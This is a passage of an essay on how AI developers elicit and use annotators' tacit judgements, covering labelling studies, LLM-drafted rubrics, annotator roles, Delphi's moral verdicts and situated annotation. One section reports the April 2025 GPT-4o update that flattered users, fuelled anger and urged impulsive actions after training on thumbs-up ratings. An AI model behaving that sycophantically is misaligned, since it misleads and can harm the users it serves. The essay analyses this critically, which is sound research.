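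In interviews and questionnaires, participants explained when each method felt easiest. Labelling suited preferences that were intuitive but hard to define, and people rated it as less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. Prompts suited clear, general preferences, such as not wanting to see calls for violence. Rules suited clear preferences about a particular topic, such as not wanting to read about a bombing. When participants ranked the methods for everyday use, no method was a significant favourite.

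These are reports of what felt easy. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the filters' accuracy for clear and unclear preferences, so labelling may not have worked better for the unclear ones. The methods also used different models. GPT-4 had already learned a good deal about insults and threats, while the model trained on the labels had to learn about them from those labels. The comparison would have been fairer if the same language model had been given both the labelled examples and the descriptions.

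In the WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and has to decide which organisation should get each donation. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipients compared pairs of organisations that differed in distance, poverty, size and how recently they had received food, and chose which should get a donation. Software fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants also wrote their own rules, giving points to each feature. They could then compare the fitted model with the rule-based one, including cases where the two disagreed, and pick the one that better represented their beliefs.

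Most picked the model fitted to their choices. They may have recognised a policy they hadn't managed to write down, as some of the doctors in Harries's study did. But they were choosing between two complete models, and a person who finds her own rules crude may prefer almost any alternative that seems more subtle. A stricter test would have included a model fitted to somebody else's choices. For annotators, disagreements between their stated criteria and the fitted model may be the most useful part. If the supervisor's annotator says particular details matter most, but the fitted model rejects a message about the motorbike, she has a specific case to explain.

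### When a machine suggests the words

In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues used a language model as the interviewer, a method that *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* calls generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 asked people open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about borderline examples, and then used the conversation to predict their answers to new cases. The topics were which articles people would like to read, when it might be ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Predictions based on the conversations were often more accurate than those based on prompts people had written or examples they had labelled, although the gains were modest. People also said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

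That last finding could be an advantage or a problem, because the participants judged the test cases after the conversation. If GPT-4 asked someone whether the baker's poverty mattered, and she then considered it in the test, the conversation would have predicted her answers partly because it had changed them.

Two systems from 2026 go further and produce a list of criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts from comments that reviewers have written beside particular passages. A language model drafts a rubric from these comments. Another model uses only the rubric to predict what the reviewer would say about a passage, and the software compares the prediction with the real comment. After each round, a model revises the criteria that seem to have caused the errors. The researchers ran ten rounds, chose the best version, and tested it on documents that had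 not been used to write it. A language model scored how well the predicted comments matched the real ones on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Task | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of research proposals | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Reviews of essays | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Scores on the two tasks with real reviewers' comments improved much less than the average. For research proposals, the gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs without a rubric. In the other seven tasks, a language model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a rubric to recover, whereas real reviewers may not follow criteria that clear. On the cybersecurity task, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43.

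The refined rubric for proposals is still readable and sensible. The first draft had five criteria, including missing citations and overly broad research questions. Refinement added others, such as literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and praise for well-described limitations. However, the reviewer had already made all these points about particular passages. The method usefully turned her scattered remarks into general rules, but it needs such remarks, so it wouldn't work for an annotator who only clicks. The reviewer also never read the rubric, so she had no chance to reject it.

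*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a system that scores a collection of texts such as student essays. A language model compares many pairs of texts and gives reasons for each verdict. Attune collects these reasons into criteria, works out scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible, and summarises the scores as rules. The user can delete a criterion, add one, change a rule or drag a text to a different score.

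Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with software that automatically improves the scoring instructions in a prompt. They used 86 imaginary casualties, 500 student essays and 500 results from product searches, all with expert scores. Each figure is the share of texts whose score exactly matched the expert score.

| Collection | Prompt, no feedback | Attune, no feedback | Prompt, with written rules | Attune, with written rules |
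|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 36% | 60% | 78% | 86% |
| Essays | 12% | 18% | 41% | 58% |
| Product searches | 54% | 56% | 56% | 62% |

The researchers supplied the feedback in these tests, taking the rules from guidelines published with each collection. The results therefore show that Attune follows instructions well once somebody has them, but not that it helps anyone find them.

A separate study with eight experts addresses that question more directly. An emergency surgeon saw blood loss among the suggested criteria and added the patient's age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. He might not have mentioned age if he had only been asked for his rules. Five of the eight experts added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. But they usually checked the criteria early on and rarely returned to them. Some added a criterion, saw that it applied to none of the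 texts, and took this as a sign that the system's list was complete, though the model could equally have misinterpreted the new criterion.

Chopra and colleagues warn that the model generated the criteria after its verdicts, to explain them, and that the criteria may not describe what caused those verdicts. An expert who accepts the list is therefore accepting a possibly mistaken account of the model's judgements. The list may also describe how she judges, but her approval is weak evidence that it does.

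### Conversations meant to change people's minds

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), by Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law, describes a method in which a language model shows a person examples of an AI system's behaviour, asks what she thinks of them, and prompts her to reflect on her answers. A second model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on her behalf. In studies with 30 people, the method was 9% to 12% more accurate than a similar one without the reflection, and it needed fewer examples than ordinary training on labels.

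Blair and colleagues say that participants construct their preferences during the dialogue. The second model keeps each person's remarks with the examples that prompted them, which suits judgements that are hard to state as a general rule. For example, the remark "Not the motorbike" makes sense when read with the message that mentioned the motorbike.

In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) use a chatbot to ask a person what she would pay attention to when making a particular choice. The chatbot summarises her answer on a card, which she can correct. The annotator's card might read "whether the message leaves the reader with something to do". She has to describe what she looks for but doesn't need a rule for how much it counts, so she might produce a good card even if she could never write a complete rubric.

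People then see pairs of other people's cards and say whether one would be a wiser guide than the other in that situation. Klingefjord and colleagues combine the answers into a "moral graph", where arrows point from one value to another that people considered wiser. In a trial, 500 Americans considered deliberately divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should advise a girl considering an abortion, and 89% felt that the process represented them well. Values from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, although nobody had told the other participants whose values these were.

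If someone reads a card and decides that it is wiser than her own, the process has worked as its designers intended. But her endorsement only shows what she accepts now, so developers can't use it to tell what guided her choices last week.

### How to catch an invented criterion

A language model can describe almost any choice in a sentence that sounds right, and someone who has been struggling to explain herself may accept that sentence with relief. Wu's annotators justified choices they hadn't made even without such help. Approving a suggested criterion therefore doesn't prove that it matches the annotator's judgement. Eight of the nine people who used EvalGen were pleased with the criteria it suggested, but when they rated how well the resulting checks matched their own marks, the average was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the checks were badly written, so the criteria weren't the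 only cause of the mismatch, but people could clearly like the wording of the criteria and still disagree with the verdicts.

People's sense that a tool matches their judgement is no better as a measure. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people write and improve rubrics. In an experiment with 36 people, those who used it felt that it matched their judgement better than users of simpler tools felt theirs did. A persuasive tool would produce that result even if it matched their judgement no better.

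An annotator may agree with a suggested criterion that does not describe how she chooses. She may then go on choosing as before, so the criterion remains wrong, or she may start to follow it because it was suggested. In the second case, the criterion will pass a test against her later choices even though it did not describe her original judgements.

Her earlier choices can't have been affected. Suppose the annotator judges 200 pairs of condolences before any conversation. The system may study 100 of these choices, and the supervisor hides the other 100. The system suggests criteria, and she edits the list until she is satisfied. Another reader, who knows only the list, predicts her hidden choices. Finally, she judges 100 new pairs, and the reader predicts those as well. If the reader can already guess 63% of her choices without a list, the results might look like this:

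| Earlier choices predicted | Later choices predicted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 82% | The list describes a criterion she already had |
| 64% | 82% | The conversation changed how she judges |
| 64% | 63% | She accepted words that don't describe her choices |
| 81% | 64% | The list described her, but she has since changed her mind |

With 100 pairs, each figure could be off by nearly 10 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. The supervisor would also need a comparison group that judged the same pairs without any conversation in between, since work by Shankar and colleagues suggests that grading alone can change people's criteria. The supervisor could then predict each annotator's choices from a colleague's list, to see whether her own list contained anything specific to her, and from the system's first draft, to see whether her editing had improved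 it.

The second row of the table needs caution, because the annotator may always have wanted to avoid burdening the bereaved but failed to notice when a message did so. In that case, the conversation might have helped her apply a value she already held, and her hurried earlier choices would be the wrong standard. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating values from mistakes, which choices alone won't solve. If the condolences she wrote to friends before she took the job never asked for a reply, that might be evidence that she already held the value.

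Two of the studies used judgements that people had made beforehand. Wang and colleagues collected their 100 test marks before anyone built a filter, and found that descriptions were no more accurate than labels. That is good evidence about how much people can convey in 15 minutes, but the participants wrote most of the words themselves. Yoshida and colleagues tested their rubrics on comments that real reviewers had written before the rubric existed, and found small gains. They did not ask anyone to approve the rubric, so its suggestions could not have persuaded anyone. By contrast, the experts who used Attune gave their own scores during the session, often after seeing the system's score, and Li and colleagues tested GATE on answers people gave after talking to it.

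The same language model may also interview thousands of annotators. If it suggests to all of them that good condolences are "specific and undemanding", their choices may grow more alike, as the criteria did when everyone in Szymanski and colleagues' study read the same answers. A company could easily mistake the increased agreement for better data. Hidden choices made before the interviews would show whether the annotators already agreed.

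## When should a system be trained on judgements nobody can explain?

Suppose the supervisor's interviews fail to uncover the annotator's criteria. She gives the same answers a month later, but the criteria she approved predict her held-out choices barely better than guessing. The supervisor can discard her choices or train on them without knowing what they are based on. The right decision depends partly on why he wanted her judgements.

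*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can have. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the wider population. Coyne doesn't discuss annotators who can't explain their choices, but the value of an unexplained choice is different in each role.

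### What a choice is worth without reasons

The table combines Coyne's recommendations with what they seem to imply for unexplained choices.

| Role | An unexplained choice counts if | Whom to ask | How to check | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The designers would have made it too | People who tend to agree with the designers | Compare with the designers' own answers | Treat it as error |
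| Evidence about a fact | She is usually right about such facts | People with relevant knowledge | Use questions with known answers | Usually go with the majority |
| Evidence about a community's views | She belongs to the community and would answer the same way again | A representative sample | Ask her again later | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | She was entitled to decide and knew what she was deciding | A random, representative group | Check how the group was chosen | Use a fair rule, such as majority vote |

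OpenAI gave its annotators the first role when it trained InstructGPT, a 2022 model that followed written instructions. Coyne reports that the researchers described aligning the model "to our preferences". The researchers answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. An annotator in this role doesn't need to explain her choices, because the designers can judge a sample of the same items and compare. The designers don't need to explain their choices either, because they can provide examples. In a 2019 project that Coyne cites, researchers gave annotators instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. However, screening for agreement removes annotators who notice something the designers missed as readily as it removes careless ones.

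When annotators judge a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, a record of accurate judgements can replace an explanation, as it did for chick sexers. Without such a record, designers need reasons more, because they can check reasons themselves. But if designers want to know whether a song lyric offends people, an annotator who is offended and can't say why is still one of the people they are trying to count. If 30% of a representative sample finds the lyric offensive, designers who remove those annotators for disagreeing with the majority discard the result they set out to measure.

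Voters don't have to give reasons. Coyne compares annotators with authority to a "mini-legislature", and argues that they have that authority only if the group represents the population and the company agrees to accept its decisions. But an unexplained choice between two messages is a poor vote. An annotator who prefers the shorter of two condolence messages hasn't voted for chatbots to write short condolences, yet the reward model may apply her preference to thousands of messages she never saw. Coyne suggests asking questions that make clear how the designers will use the answers, such as whether a system should be able to produce a certain output. Designers could also show the group how the trained model behaves and ask them to approve or reject it.

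The same set of choices can support different decisions. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer "I'm praying for you and your dad" to the message about the tomatoes. If the annotators are extending the designers' judgement, and the designers prefer the tomato message, the designers should overrule them. If the question is which message would comfort this colleague more, the 60 votes are weak evidence unless the annotators know something about him. If the question is what people in general prefer, and the sample is representative, the answer is 60% to 40%. If the annotators have the authority to decide, and do so by majority, they have chosen the prayer message.

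Coyne thinks developers should separate the qualities they care about and choose a role for each. For example, a company may reasonably decide on its chatbot's tone, while the public should have more say about how it handles political controversy. This is harder when judgements are tacit. An annotator who knows only that message A sounds right can't say how much of her preference comes from A's tone and how much from B's religious language. The designers could vary these features separately, as in earlier experiments, but only after somebody has thought of them.

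Some disagreement that looks like a clash of tacit standards may come from vague instructions that leave annotators answering different questions. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have answered according to company policy, community standards or their own views. They might not have been able to describe this dilemma.

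### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to act on a judgement that its own experts couldn't fully explain. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

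Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time with each new model, informally called "vibe checks". These testers know the company's written principles for how a model should behave, but OpenAI also relies on their judgement and taste. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, although the company had discussed that risk for some time. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

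The episode is only a limited argument for trusting people who can't explain themselves, because OpenAI gave too little weight to some unexplained judgements and too much to others. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which usually come without reasons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, a bias that researchers had already found in preference data. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admits that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

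Coyne leaves open whether confusion about annotators' roles helps to explain sycophancy, but it seems to in this case. The testers were extending OpenAI's own standard, which they knew well. The users were showing what they liked at that moment, and their clicks may have been accurate evidence of that, but OpenAI treated the clicks as evidence of what was good for users. Someone whose chatbot encourages him to resign in anger may give it a thumbs-up. A month later he may regret resigning, but his rating won't change.

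One case can't show how reliable the testers are, and this one is well known because their unease turned out to be justified. Suppose one update in ten is seriously flawed, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 flawed ones and 18 good ones, so an objection would be right only 31% of the time. That would justify delaying an update for a few days to find out what is bothering them, but not abandoning it.

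In its first public response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the model's training and instructions and to add more safeguards for honesty. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try models earlier, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when trials with users look good. This last commitment matters most for tacit judgement, because a sycophancy test will catch only a fault that people have already identified.

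OpenAI doesn't say how many testers must object, or how strongly. It could ask them to record their verdicts separately, before they see any test results, and to attach the conversations that made them uneasy. Other testers could then compare those conversations with the old model's replies to the same requests. Even if nobody could name the problem, the company would learn whether other testers shared the unease and which conversations prompted it.

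### A crowd's verdicts on right and wrong

Some researchers have trained models on moral verdicts without written rules to check them against. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mainly by educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi reads a short description of a situation and gives a verdict. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On new situations, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples.

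Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for learning from verdicts instead of rules. A machine has trouble applying general rules when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. Collecting many people's verdicts also leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They take the idea from John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that philosophers could discover values people had never stated by asking them to judge a range of cases and looking for patterns in their judgements.

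*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), criticises an earlier version of Delphi, partly because its verdicts mix different kinds of reason. Delphi produced "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if you're Mormon and for drinking coffee if you're pregnant. The first presumably reflects a religious rule and the second a health concern. Someone who has left the church, or whose coffee is decaffeinated, needs to know the reason to tell whether the verdict applies to her.

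Talat and colleagues' main objection is that an average of moral judgements can't justify a moral conclusion. They contrast moral judgements with guesses in a contest to estimate an ox's weight, where the average was very close. Anyone could check that average by weighing the ox, but no measurement can settle a moral question. They note that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in places a majority shares it, so a model could reproduce local opinion accurately and still be badly wrong.

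Even if moral questions have right answers, agreement among annotators wouldn't show that they had found them. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. In both cases the votes will typically split about 60 to 40, so the designers can't tell from the votes whether the majority is likely to be right.

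Jiang and colleagues say Delphi describes people's moral judgements, and that they themselves don't necessarily endorse those judgements. Talat and colleagues reply that labelling actions right or wrong prescribes behaviour, whatever the system's makers intend. This reply is convincing if the system gives people advice, but less so if researchers use it only to study opinion. In Coyne's terms, Delphi is quite good evidence about the moral views of the crowdworkers whose judgements it learned, but much weaker evidence about what is right. The crowdworkers also had no authority to decide moral questions for everyone else. Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions.

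The researchers also tested whether Delphi had absorbed prejudices. They combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements and about 6% of those that mentioned economic status. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about what rights people have in practice, which the verdicts alone didn't show.

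Rawls later argued that principles and people's judgements of cases should correct each other. Jiang and colleagues built a version of Delphi to do this. It breaks a situation into parts, adds verdicts based on ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and searches for the combination with the fewest contradictions. Its accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult cases collected from Delphi's public website but fell by 2.0% on the crowdworkers' ordinary verdicts.

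People can read which rules and partial verdicts led to each result, so they have something to dispute. These justify the verdict, but they aren't necessarily the crowdworkers' reasons for reaching it. A justification may still be enough for someone who wants to challenge the verdict.

### Labels without their circumstances

Delphi can respond to circumstances only if the description mentions them. "Telling a patient that he'll be fine" leaves out the odds, the telephone and what the man said on admission, all of which could change the nurse's verdict. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argued in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024) that ordinary preference data have the same fault. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social position affects what they can know. In their view, the situation affects how people interpret a value such as fairness, how they pursue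 it and how they rank it against other values. People are often unaware of these values until a case brings them out.

An annotator might ask a chatbot how to deal with stress and see two replies, one offering practical ways of coping and the other sympathy. If she is acutely stressed at that moment and wants support, she will pick the sympathetic one. The record contains her choice but not her state of mind, so the model learns to favour sympathy even for people who want practical help.

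In the example, a majority vote could be misleading. Suppose 30% of annotators are acutely stressed and all of them choose sympathy, while only 40% of the others do. Sympathy wins 58% of the votes, although most people who aren't acutely stressed prefer practical advice. More votes wouldn't correct this, just as they wouldn't correct for the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect among annotators, but a record of who was stressed would help.

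Arzberger and colleagues propose *situated annotation*, which would collect each judgement together with the annotator's reasons, values and situation. Users would continue the process after release by describing their own circumstances, because developers can't foresee all of them. They cite research in which asking annotators for reasons made their labels more reliable, apparently because it forced them to reflect. It's unclear whether reasons also help with tacit judgements, since students who analysed their reasons before rating jams agreed less with experts than students who didn't.

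The proposal is also hard to carry out. Arzberger and colleagues include mood, culture, religion and personal experience in their definition of a situation, and describe its factors as nearly infinite. No form could record them all, and annotators may not want to tell an employer about their religion or state of mind. A simpler version would keep the full conversation with every label and ask annotators one question from the critical decision method: "What would have changed your answer?" The stressed annotator might reply, "If I'd had time to try any of it." That would give developers a reason not to apply her choice to everyone.

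### Who owes an explanation?

Talat and colleagues argue that ethical judgement depends on debate, which requires people to know which norms are being applied and to be able to contest them. When a model combines thousands of verdicts, the result may be a view that no one holds, so nobody has to defend it. Some legal systems, including the European Union's, let people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights. If a website deletes someone's comment and tells her only that most annotators would have deleted it, she has no specific claim to dispute. If it tells her that the comment contains a threat, she can reply that she was quoting a threat she had received. Philosophers such as Annas and Hills would expect a good judge to be able to give this kind of explanation.

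But if developers train only on judgements that come with good reasons, they will lose some of their best judges. The senior nurse would do badly on a form that asked for her criteria, while a fluent colleague with worse judgement might do well. Coyne refers to the view that people in a particular social position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss, and warns that excluding a group from shared judgements can wrong its members. Someone may immediately recognise an insult to her community but struggle to explain it to a company in another country. Demanding reasons would also encourage people to invent them, as many of Wu's annotators did for choices they hadn't made.

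These arguments conflict only if the person who makes the judgement must also justify the decision. It is reasonable for the annotator to owe the company only an honest and careful answer. The company chose her, decided how to interpret her answer and put the system into use, so it should explain the result to the people affected. With GPT-4o, OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly. Coyne warns that companies can avoid this responsibility by advertising the independence of their experts or public representatives while keeping most of the control.

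A company could explain how it chose its annotators, how it tested their judgements and why it trusted them. That might satisfy someone who dislikes a chatbot's condolences, since she can write her own, but it wouldn't satisfy someone whose comment the system removed. Evidence that the annotators are usually right gives her reason to think the removal was probably correct, but it doesn't tell her what was wrong with the comment, and her case may be an exception.

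An unexplained judgement can justify an investigation without deciding its outcome. When an experienced neonatal nurse senses that a baby is becoming ill, a doctor can order a blood test before anyone knows what she noticed. Similarly, a model trained on annotators' unexplained reactions could send an online comment to a human moderator, who would delete it only if he could name the rule it broke. The comment's writer could then dispute his reading of the rule or the comment. Some harmful comments would stay up because nobody could say what was wrong with them. The website would have to decide whether that was worse than deleting harmless comments for reasons nobody could explain.
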